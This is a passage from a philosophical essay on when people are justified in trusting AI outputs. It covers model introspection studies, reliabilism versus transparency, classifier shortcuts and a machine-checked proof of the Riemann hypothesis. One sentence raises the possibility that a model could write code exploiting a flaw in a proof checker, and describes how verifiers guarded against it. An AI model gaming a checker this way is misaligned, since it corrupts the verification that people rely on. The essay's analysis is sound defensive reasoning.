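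In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences in a list and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published training stages, which one they had altered. The finished base model was right 89.6 per cent of the time. But a simple probe found the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time, and even when the network still had random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time, against a chance rate of about 11 per cent. A large disturbance leaves an easily readable trace even in an untrained network, so reporting its location doesn't require much access to the computation.

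### Stated reasons that match the real ones

Most of these experiments ask about disturbances that never occur in ordinary use. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to the question a user would ask. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products on behalf of fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. One of these, Gregor Samsa, chose between washing machines, and the correct choice was the machine with the higher value of

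U = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅

where each x is a rescaled attribute such as noise or price, and each p is the weight that Samsa gives it. The model saw only the choices, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state the weights.

Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but its stated weights had a correlation of only about 0.25 with those implied by its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, so the model's stated weights roughly matched the ones it was acting on, although nobody had trained it to state them.

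A model's accurate statements about its choices could still come from a separate source. Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much each newly trained part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, in 32 models that reported accurately and 32 that did not. On a scale where 1 means that the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, the accurate models averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. Both tasks depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, while choosing depended most on layer 49 in the others. This is evidence of grounding, though partial, and the setting is narrow.

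Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show how a model's reports can be accurate without being grounded. They trained small models to report a particular neuron's activation, then replaced that activation with a different value while the models ran.

| Reports of natural values | Reports of replaced values | Likely explanation |
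|---|---|---|
| accurate | inaccurate | the model uses something correlated with the value |
| inaccurate | accurate | the model detects only the tampering |
| accurate | accurate | the model's report depends on the value |

Ordinary training usually led to the first pattern, called causal bypass. Training that also included replaced values produced much better-grounded reports, and the advantage was greater on unfamiliar kinds of text. The ability didn't extend to neurons or layers that the training had left out.

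Geiping's *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) also trained models to report internal facts that researchers can check, such as which of 256 components in a layer ranked highest for a certain word. The models learned this quickly. Geiping compares this ability to the sense of where one's limbs are, and doubts that introspection is a sense at all. Some philosophers hold that people answer "do I believe it will rain?" by thinking about the weather rather than by examining their own minds. A model could likewise find out whether it believes that Austin is the capital of Texas by thinking about Texas. But that wouldn't reveal whether its answer came from a representation of the state or from a memorised sentence.

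### What follows for the model and for the person asking

An internalist who requires a knower to identify the grounds of each belief should say that language models know little of what they output from memory. Noticing a planted concept in a fifth of trials is far from being able to tell why one gave an ordinary answer. Atkinson and colleagues' result suggests that this limit applies to particular models and tasks, not to every network. An internalist who requires only that the ground be available can credit models with more knowledge, at least when an answer actually depends on a passage in the prompt or on working the model has written out. Either kind of internalist has to apply the same standard to people, who also invent reasons.

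For an externalist, Haiku can know that 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing how it adds. Its statements about itself are further outputs, and their reliability is a separate question. A reliabilist could accept reports that involve causal bypass as long as the correlation behind them holds, but Tang and colleagues' results on unfamiliar text are a reason to doubt that it will.

A model's explanation of its answer can be checked as an argument, as anyone can check the carrying in 36 + 59, but it is much weaker as evidence of what produced the answer. Suppose a model recommends a test for kidney disease and cites the patient's blood results. A doctor can judge whether those results call for the test. But the explanation gives her little reason to rule out the influence of the patient's age or a colleague's note in the file, and asking the model about them may only produce another plausible reply.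 She would learn more by removing the note and running the case again to see whether the recommendation changes.

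## Relying on an output without looking inside

A doctor who removes a colleague's note from a case and runs the model again learns something about how it reaches its recommendations, but she still hasn't looked inside it. Most people who use a model just read the answer and either believe it or don't. Many philosophers think that being unable to see parts of the computation threatens a user's justification for believing the answer.

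### Opacity

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) explains the idea with Humphreys's own comparison to mathematical proof. A mathematician becomes justified in believing a theorem by going through its proof line by line, but nobody can go through a large computation that way.

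Opacity is relative to a person, so a network may be more opaque to its users than to its developers. Humphreys also defined a stronger kind, essential opacity, in which a person cannot know all the relevant elements because of the kind of being she is. He attributed the opacity of simulations to their speed, since a person could in principle examine every step if the computer ran slowly enough. Neural networks add a further difficulty, which Humphreys called "representational opacity" and Ratti (2026) discusses in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Someone who slowed Gemma down could watch every multiplication and still not know which numbers represent Texas.

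The threat to justification can be put as an argument:

1. A person is justified in believing the result of a computation only if someone can check the steps that produced it.
2. Nobody can check the steps that produce a network's output.
3. So nobody is justified in believing a network's output.

Researchers have traced some of the steps behind some outputs, so the premise that nobody can check those steps is a little too strong. Reliabilists reject the other premise, that a belief is justified only if someone can check the steps behind it, because people are justified in believing what they see and remember even though hardly anyone knows how eyesight or memory works.

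### Two definitions of justification

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) compares two views of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output. On the transparency view, the person is justified if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm computed the output, and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm computed it that way. Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time.

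His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. A defender of transparency would point to the system's map of drugs, genes and diseases, which shows that baricitinib acts on two proteins that help viruses infect cells, while some rival drugs act on only one. A reliabilist would ask how the developers selected and tested the data and the search method, and whether the system's suggestions tend to be good.

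Taken literally, the transparency definition is too broad, because it doesn't require the computation to be a good one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the cosine of 23,423, its circuit diagram suggested that it was guessing. A person who had seen convincing evidence of the guess would meet both conditions, but would hardly be justified in believing the answer. The definition must also require that computations of this kind tend to give true results, so it still depends on reliability.

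The reliabilist definition is permissive in a different way. Suppose nine out of ten chatbots are useless, and someone picks the reliable one at random. By this definition, she is justified in believing whatever it outputs. An internalist would object that she is no better off than Norman, the clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Durán can reply that people have ways of recognising reliable systems, but his definition doesn't require the believer to use them.

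Durán also says that reliability is a propensity rather than a track record, so a system that has been right a hundred times by luck isn't reliable. He follows William Alston, for whom a reliable method usually gives favourable results "over an appropriate range of cases".

### Three kinds of indicator

People can't observe a propensity directly, so Durán describes three types of indicators of it: the algorithm's technical performance, its place in scientific practice, and its reception by a community.

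Technical performance includes how developers collect data, choose a design, handle errors and validate outputs. A team that predicts the course of a disease, for example, can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients. Past failures matter too, such as those of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose when the software failed.

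Indicators from scientific practice concern whether an algorithm draws on accepted concepts, theories and expertise. In the 2025 preprint of *Beyond transparency*, Durán imagines a version of BenevolentAI that uses no medical theory and proposes the same drug from patterns in the data alone. He thinks researchers would not be justified in believing its output until they had fitted it into what they know about Covid-19 and run clinical trials. Expertise can also be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology seemed to recommend cancer treatments successfully in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best.

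The social indicators include replication and debate. After BenevolentAI picked out baricitinib, other researchers warned that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The team accepted limits on its use, and further laboratory tests supported the original choice. Durán also describes a system that correctly learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Doctors would expect a risk score to compare patients who receive the same care, but the patients in these records had received different care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of this score could make a dangerous mistake, even though its statistics were accurate.

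Durán doesn't say how much each indicator should count or what to do when they conflict, and he admits that these questions are open.

### A classifier of criminal faces

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a convolutional network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without a criminal conviction, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network labelled each face "criminal" or "non-criminal", and its area under the ROC curve was 0.954.

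The score is the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but the share of correct labels depends on where one sets the threshold.

Wu and Zhang then gave the photographs random labels and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. This is evidence that the original score did not come from memorising labels, and that the photographs of the two groups differed in some way. The test doesn't show what the difference was. Wu and Zhang considered lighting, angle and clothing, among other things, but a subtler difference in how the two sets of photographs were produced could also have led to the original score.

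Durán concludes that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on the basis of this network, however accurate it is. Few people would disagree, but it is not obvious that reliabilism can explain why the accusation would be unjustified. By Durán's own definition, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable system generated it. So if the network were right about most people, believing its outputs would be justified.

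Durán also uses the example to argue against transparency. He says Wu and Zhang's reasoning is circular because they justify the network's output by the same functions that computed it. But a test score compares outputs with labels, so it isn't a fact about the network's inner workings, and Durán himself lists high accuracy among the technical indicators of reliability. The example is therefore more of a problem for a simple reliabilism than for transparency.

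His better argument is that the network isn't connected to what people know about crime. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, which differ between places and change over time, while a face stays much the same. A reliabilist can use this background knowledge too.

One option for Durán is to treat the claim that crime depends on laws and circumstances as evidence about reliability. If the claim is true, a link between faces and convictions in one set of photographs will probably not hold elsewhere. The network would then be unreliable over the appropriate range of cases, and the verdict would follow from Durán's definition. But it would depend on a prediction that could turn out to be false, so Durán couldn't say that accuracy makes no difference.

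The alternative is to require a connection to accepted theory, however accurate the output is. This gives the conclusion he wants, but it is no longer reliabilism, and it seems too strict, since people used litmus to test for acids for centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. The network's output about a face is different partly because there is so much evidence against the idea behind it. Reliabilism can explain why that evidence matters, but the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

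### The generality problem

Choosing "the appropriate range of cases" is difficult, and epistemologists call this the generality problem. Only a class of outputs can have an error rate, and each output belongs to many classes.

A hypothetical use of the face classifier shows how much this matters. Suppose that it correctly classifies 90 per cent of criminals and 90 per cent of everyone else, where "criminal" just means having a conviction or being wanted. In the study, about 730 of the 1,850 photographs showed such people. Suppose the police then use the classifier in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom fit the description. It flags 90 of these 100 people, but also 990 of the other 9,900.

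| Class of outputs | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All labels in the study | 90% |
| "Criminal" labels in the study | 85% |
| All labels in the town | 90% |
| "Criminal" labels in the town | 8% |

When the network labels someone in the town a criminal, the label belongs both to a broad class of labels that are right 90 per cent of the time and to a narrower class that are right 8 per cent of the time. The 8 per cent figure is clearly more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe the label. But narrower classes aren't always better. The narrowest class contains only the label itself, so it is 100 per cent reliable if the label is true and completely unreliable if it is false, which would make reliability the same thing as truth.

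The same goes for Gemma's answer about Dallas. The model was right about just over half of the cities it was tested on, but its record might be better for large cities, or for answers that it gives a probability above 90 per cent. Reliabilism alone doesn't determine which of these records counts. Durán cites Stefan Buijsman, who argues that judging reliability requires a method for choosing the range of cases. A natural way is to group outputs by the mechanism that produced them, but that would require looking inside the model.

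*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes a network trained on about a million simulated galaxies. From the properties of a single galaxy, it could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10 per cent. But after training on galaxies from one simulation program, it failed on galaxies from another. Real galaxies come from neither program, so the network's success on simulated galaxies from one program is weak evidence that it would work on real ones.

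Humphreys raised a related objection, that rare errors can be serious enough to undermine trust in a system that is nearly always right. Durán's examples include the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software failed when converting a value for the rocket's horizontal velocity to a format that cannot hold numbers above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, but Ariane 5 flew differently. The severity of a possible error is a reason to demand more evidence before launching a rocket, but it doesn't change how often the software is right. The failure matters to reliability because it showed that the engineers had relied on a record from the wrong class of flights.

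### Instrument, expert or neither

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks and asks what kind of reliance this is. He thinks a good test score is not enough. Several networks can score equally well on a test but behave differently in use, and real data often contain more unusual cases than any test covers.

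Duede argues that neural networks differ from the instruments scientists rely on, such as Geiger counters and simulations. A Geiger counter works because radiation passing through its gas sets off a cascade of electrons. The user doesn't need to understand this, because the physical process is the same every time. Users of a simulation know which equations it solves and why its method approximates the solution. Duede says that no direct physical process connects a network's output with its subject, and that nobody knows what general principles the network applies.

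Training does connect a network to its subject, if indirectly, which gives some support to the comparison with a thermometer. But the connection is less dependable than a physical law. Mercury expands the same way in Denmark and the United States, while the patterns that Watson for Oncology used did not carry over as well from one country to the other.

Duede also considers whether we can trust a network as we trust an expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still believe the theorem because a respected mathematician says she has proved it. The physicist has good reason to think that the proof exists and that other mathematicians can check it. Duede adopts John Hardwig's view that a chain of such trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence. He argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can evaluate them, so a chain that leads to a network doesn't end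 with such a person.

He concludes that trust in networks is new, and that it must come from studying them by observation and experiment. His argument against treating networks as experts is strongest when the output is a bare answer. Current models often write out an argument as well, and a reader who can see that the argument is sound has a reason to believe the conclusion.

### Images of black holes

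Scientists rarely rely on a network alone, so Duede's choice between instrument and expert is less pressing in practice. The Event Horizon Telescope, which links radio telescopes around the world, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. Its data have large gaps, so many images fit the data, and an algorithm has to make assumptions to fill the gaps. The analysis is also slow. The 2019 image used data from 2017, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021.

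Machine learning could speed this up, and Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers don't need to understand how an algorithm works in order to trust it, as long as certain conditions hold:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may have introduced.
3. They have tested it on a domain that they have already explored by other means.
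4. In new domains, its results agree with those of independent methods.

In an earlier project, volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails in Hubble telescope pictures, and researchers used these to train a network. The network then found 2,487 new candidates, of which astronomers confirmed 1,701, or 68 per cent. Someone who believed in a trail only because the network had flagged it would have been wrong about a third of the time, if all the unconfirmed candidates were errors. The astronomers were much better placed because they looked at the candidates themselves, and the network was most useful for narrowing down where they had to look.

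A harder case is PRIMO, a machine learning method that produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO, which isn't a neural network in its current form, learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes. Doboszewski and Elder worry more about the simulations than about how PRIMO works. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, none of the simulations satisfied all eleven observational constraints, and astronomers can't tell which assumptions are at fault. A method trained on these simulations could reproduce their errors.

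PRIMO's agreement with older results is also weaker support than it seems, because its simulations used an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the 2019 image, and it analysed the same 2017 data. Two independent methods that each have a 10 per cent chance of adding a certain false feature to an image will both add it 1 per cent of the time. If the error comes from a shared assumption, both may add it 10 per cent of the time, and the second result then adds no evidence that the feature is real. Doboszewski and Elder therefore advise against trusting details finer than the telescope itself can resolve.

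These conditions address the generality problem by restricting a method to cases similar to those used to test it. Applying them still requires background knowledge, since astronomers need physics to decide which possibilities are reasonable and which cases are similar.

### Outputs that carry their own check

If a model outputs that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. It doesn't matter how the model found them. Even a model that was wrong 99 times out of 100 could give a person knowledge in this way, because her warrant would come from the multiplication. Duede similarly argues that opacity doesn't matter in science where scientists can verify an output independently.

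Some proofs are too long for people to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians believed the theorem partly because of a computer experiment.

Tyler Burge disagreed, arguing that a person is entitled to accept a statement that she understands and that someone or something presents to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. She doesn't first have to establish that the source is reliable, because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. Burge extended this to computer proofs, since a computer can pass on reasoning that people have built into it. He held that a person has to look at the screen to take in the message, but that what she sees there is not part of her warrant for the theorem.

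This fits a program with built-in rules of logic better than it fits a language model. Language models can produce convincing proofs that contain mistakes, and a reader who knows this has a strong reason not to accept a model's bare claim that it has proved something. She needs a way to check the proof without relying on the model.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, which for any complex number s with a real part above 1 is

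ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. This matters because the zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks proofs using basic axioms of logic. The kernel could have a bug, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and different versions are unlikely to share a bug.

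The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof.

The checkers establish that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement can easily differ from what its author meant. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgot this could prove a theorem about subtraction that is correct in Lean but is not the one they intended.

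Such a mistake is unlikely here for several reasons. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, where any mathematician could examine it, so the statement was not written for this proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland confirmed that Alpöge's files prove Mathlib's version. He found that they rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and don't assume the hypothesis itself. He also tested whether the proof yields other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, which is useful because an error in the formal statement would probably break the equivalence.

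None of these checks involved Claude's activations. If a probe had found that Claude represented the hypothesis as false, this would have been a discovery about Claude, and the proof would have been just as good. In terms of probability,

P(hypothesis is true | proof passes, Claude's representations) = P(hypothesis is true | proof passes)

as long as the check is sound. The one way in which the model could matter is by writing code that exploits a flaw in the checker. The verifiers guarded against this by exporting the proof as inert data, away from any malicious code in the original files, and by running different checkers on it.

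Nobody has read all 17 million lines, and Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". If a chain of trust has to end with someone who has gone through the evidence, as Hardwig thought, nobody yet knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It seems better to end the chain with a check whose rules people understand and which others can repeat, and one of the checkers Sutherland used took less than half an hour.

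The proof is still opaque by Humphreys's definition, since nobody knows all of its steps. But a mathematician can find out exactly what any line means and which rule allows it, something she can't do with most of the numbers inside Claude. She may still not understand why the hypothesis is true. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are now trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists can follow.

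Most questions have no checker like this. A person can look up the capital of Texas in an atlas, but no program can confirm that a patient needs a test for kidney disease. The patient's doctor has to rely on the model's record with similar patients, on other evidence about this patient, or on what someone can find out about how the model works.

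## What inspection adds to the warrant for an output

A doctor who wants to know whether a patient needs a test for kidney disease has no program that can check a model's answer. If someone has looked inside the model, what they found might lead her to trust the answer more, or less, for this patient. It might also suggest something about the disease. For example, if the model relies on a blood value that nobody had connected with kidney disease, that value may have something to do with how the disease works. But showing this would take further evidence, which she doesn't need in order to judge the model's answer.

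### A marker on a scan

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on 1,000 chest scans, and the classifier labels 94.2 per cent of them correctly. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Most scans carry a small marker. The ward that treats most of the lung patients uses a different marker from the other wards, so the marker shows whether a patient was staying there.

| Scans | Number | Labelled correctly | Share |
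|---|---|---|---|
| With a marker | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Without a marker | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 94.2% |

A doctor has a scan with no marker, and the classifier labels it "healthy". While 94.2 per cent is the only figure she has, she has good reason to believe the label. Then a researcher examines the activations, finds a direction that represents the marker, and shows that the classifier does much worse without it. The doctor now knows that the classifier lacked its main clue for her patient, so the relevant figure is 60 per cent. This finding is an undercutting defeater, because it removes most of the support for "healthy" without providing evidence that the patient is ill.

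The 60 per cent figure comes from the test, not the inspection, and anyone could have calculated it by sorting the scans by marker. But they could also have sorted them by the patient's age, the machine or the day of the week, and with enough ways of sorting, some groups will show poor results by chance. Inspection gives a reason to sort by the marker, which partly answers the generality problem.

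The finding also matters for marked scans. The classifier still classifies 98 per cent of them correctly in this hospital. But the marker would be useless as a clue in a hospital where every ward uses the same one, so a doctor there shouldn't rely on that record.

Real networks have had much the same fault. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. The X-rays of infected and uninfected people came from different sources, and the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between an infected and an uninfected person's X-ray changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The networks' performance fell by about half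 at new hospitals.

Geneformer and scGPT are neural networks trained on records of which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists would like to use such networks to predict what happens when they silence a gene. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) extracted more than 107,000 features from the two networks and found a great deal of organised biology among them. Kendiukhov then compared the features with gene-silencing experiments in real cells for 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. The features responded specifically to a factor's own targets in only 3 of the 48 cases, and in 5 after a control that used several tissues. A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), found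 that effects traced through the networks matched the direction of the real change 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

Kendiukhov concludes that the networks have mostly learned which genes are active together, not which genes control which. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both. The finding therefore undercuts a network's prediction that silencing gene A will reduce the activity of gene B, but not an output that depends only on which genes are active together, such as a guess at a cell's type. Tests of the networks' outputs also give reason to doubt predictions of the first kind. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a study in which networks of this kind did no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of changes like silencing a gene.

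### Familiar names

Inspection can also undercut a natural reason for trusting a chatbot, that it declines to answer when it lacks the information. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar, and Haiku replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. When they gave it the same question as a sentence to continue, outside the conversation format, it produced a made-up answer, pickleball.

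Their diagrams suggest how the assistant avoids doing this. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". To test this, the team activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the question about Jordan, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty.

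The default refusal can switch off when it shouldn't. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. In the question about Karpathy, some of the features for familiar people and known answers were weakly active. When the team suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined that question too, which suggests it had recognised his name without having the fact it was asked for.

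A user might believe Haiku's answer because she assumes it would have said so if it didn't know. This mechanism undercuts her reasoning, especially for obscure questions about famous people. It doesn't show that any particular answer is false, so she would have to check a bibliography to find out that Karpathy didn't write the paper.

The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku 3.5 decline the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had an interesting effect only when they were much stronger than the features' natural activity. The model also dates from 2024, and a different mechanism may determine when a newer model answers.

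### Support from hidden layers

If a network's internal states differ when it is about to make a mistake, a program could use them to decide which outputs to accept. In *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) proposed an early version of this for classifiers, based on the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. They treated the classifier's label as its belief and looked for a justification in the training examples that the network represents as similar to the input.

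For an input x, their program takes the activations in a few chosen layers. In each layer i, it finds the training examples whose activations lie within a fixed distance of those for x, and collects their labels in a set S_i(x). The justification J(x) contains every label that appears in any of these sets, but it is empty if any layer has no neighbours at all. The program then compares J(x) with the classifier's own label, g(x):

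| Condition | Verdict | Example, if the classifier outputs "7" |
|---|---|---|
| J(x) contains g(x) and nothing else | "I know" | all the neighbours are 7s |
| J(x) contains g(x) and other labels | "I may know" | some neighbours are 7s and some are 1s |
| J(x) does not contain g(x) | "I don't know" | one layer has no neighbours |

Virani and colleagues dropped the requirement that the label be true, because a running program can't check this. "I know" therefore means only that the label has support, and the label can still be false.

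They compared their method with a simpler rule that accepts a label if the network gives it a high enough probability. The table shows how many labels each method accepted for two sets of pictures, and how many of those were correct. The altered pictures contain small changes calculated to fool the network.

| Pictures | Simple rule: accepted | Simple rule: correct | Hidden layers: accepted | Hidden layers: correct |
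|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 62.2% | 99.8% | 59.0% | 99.7% |
| Altered digits | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0% | – |
| Traffic signs | 46.6% | 100% | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| Altered traffic signs | 63.1% | 6.4% | 14.0% | 1.5% |

Checking the hidden layers made little difference for ordinary pictures. For altered pictures, the simple rule accepted most of the labels, and nearly all of those were wrong. Checking the hidden layers was much better at detecting wrong labels, though it still accepted 14 per cent of the labels for altered traffic signs.

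This method would probably not have caught the fault in the scan classifier. If most training scans with the lung ward's marker came from ill patients, a healthy patient's scan with that marker may have activations close to those of the ill patients' scans. Its neighbours would then be labelled "ill", and the program would report "I know". The support for the output depends on the network's own measure of similarity, which the marker helped to shape.

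Researchers have since trained probes to recognise errors in language models, with mixed results. The truth probes that Poulis and colleagues tested were less reliable when a model had to calculate or count. Tran's probe gave higher scores to wrong answers once the model had repeated them, so a program that relied on it would have assigned them more confidence. These studies used small open models, so they don't establish how well a probe would work in the strongest models of late 2026, whose activations outsiders can't read.

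### Whether inspection can raise warrant

So far inspection has only given reasons for doubt. But if an alarm is a reason to trust an output less, its absence should be a reason to trust the output more. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A probe raises an alarm for 14 of the 20 wrong answers and for 8 of the 80 right ones. (These numbers are also invented.)

| | Answers | Right | Share right |
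|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| No alarm | 78 | 72 | 92% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

This is no accident of the numbers. The overall share of right answers is a weighted average:

P(right) = P(alarm) × P(right | alarm) + P(no alarm) × P(right | no alarm)

If one of the two shares is below the average, the other must be above it.

A clean result is stronger evidence against a fault when the search was more likely to find one. Suppose there is an even chance that a classifier relies on a marker. If the search would detect this reliance nine times out of ten, a clean result reduces its probability from 50 to about 9 per cent. If the search would detect it only one time in ten, a clean result reduces the probability only to about 47 per cent.

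Some philosophers would still say that the clean result adds no warrant. If Burge is right that people are entitled to accept an intelligible message by default, inspection could only remove reasons for doubt. Inspection also doesn't make the model any more reliable, as a reliabilist might object, but it does change how the user forms beliefs. She used to believe every answer, and was right 80 per cent of the time. If she now believes only the answers that raise no alarm, she is right 92 per cent of the time, so a reliabilist can agree that she has more warrant. An internalist can agree too, because the user has a reason she can access.

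Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that nobody can plausibly judge how reliable a model is unless the model is interpretable. Any estimate of a model's errors rests on assumptions, because infinitely many models fit the same data and disagree about new cases. Repeating the test can't remove this problem, so people need some other reason to prefer one set of assumptions. For Scorzato, a model's interpretability depends closely on the complexity of its assumptions, and those of neural networks are very complex. One symptom is that image classifiers can assign more than 99 per cent confidence to wrong labels.

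This argument is a poor defence of inspection, because a diagram of how a network produced one output doesn't make the whole network any simpler. But it does highlight that inspection can help identify which features of a case affect the model's output. A test record supports a new output only if we assume that the new case resembles the tested ones in those features.

Inspection can raise warrant most when a person can judge the steps it reveals. Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku chose visual disturbances. In the diagram, the features for pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not mentioned. These promoted features for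 its other symptoms. When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Haiku chose loss of appetite instead, which would fit a disease of the bile ducts or gallbladder. A doctor who saw this would learn that Haiku used relevant findings and a sensible diagnosis to reach its answer.

Another patient was tired and short of breath, with swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, also a good question. But the features for the heart condition most closely associated with chest pain received only weak input from his symptoms, and the team couldn't tell whether Haiku had compared possible diagnoses. The diagram gives a doctor much less reason to trust this suggestion, though she may still find it sensible. Lindsey and colleagues warn that such diagrams are not a reason to rely on a model's medical answers without an expert.

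### From the model's structure to the world's

In the case of pre-eclampsia, the doctor already knew how the disease works and could use this to assess the model. Scientists sometimes hope to go in the other direction, and learn how a disease works from a model that predicts it well. Oh and Jin argue that this can't succeed on the strength of the model and its explanation alone. They represent the inference as a chain:

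f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the phenomenon, h* is a model trained to predict it, and g* is an explanation of the model. Each arrow points from an approximation to what it approximates. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether a model is reliable, people compare its outputs with what happens in the world.
2. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, people compare it with the model.
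3. Neither comparison involves the structure of the phenomenon, meaning the causes and mechanisms behind what happens.
4. So a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not justify a claim about that structure, however reliable and faithful they are.

A hallway light provides a small example. There is a switch at each end of the hall, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Let a and b be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Two tiny neural networks, each with two hidden units, can predict the light perfectly. The counting network computes

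max(0, a + b) − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

and the comparing network computes

max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

| a | b | Hidden units, counting network | Hidden units, comparing network | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

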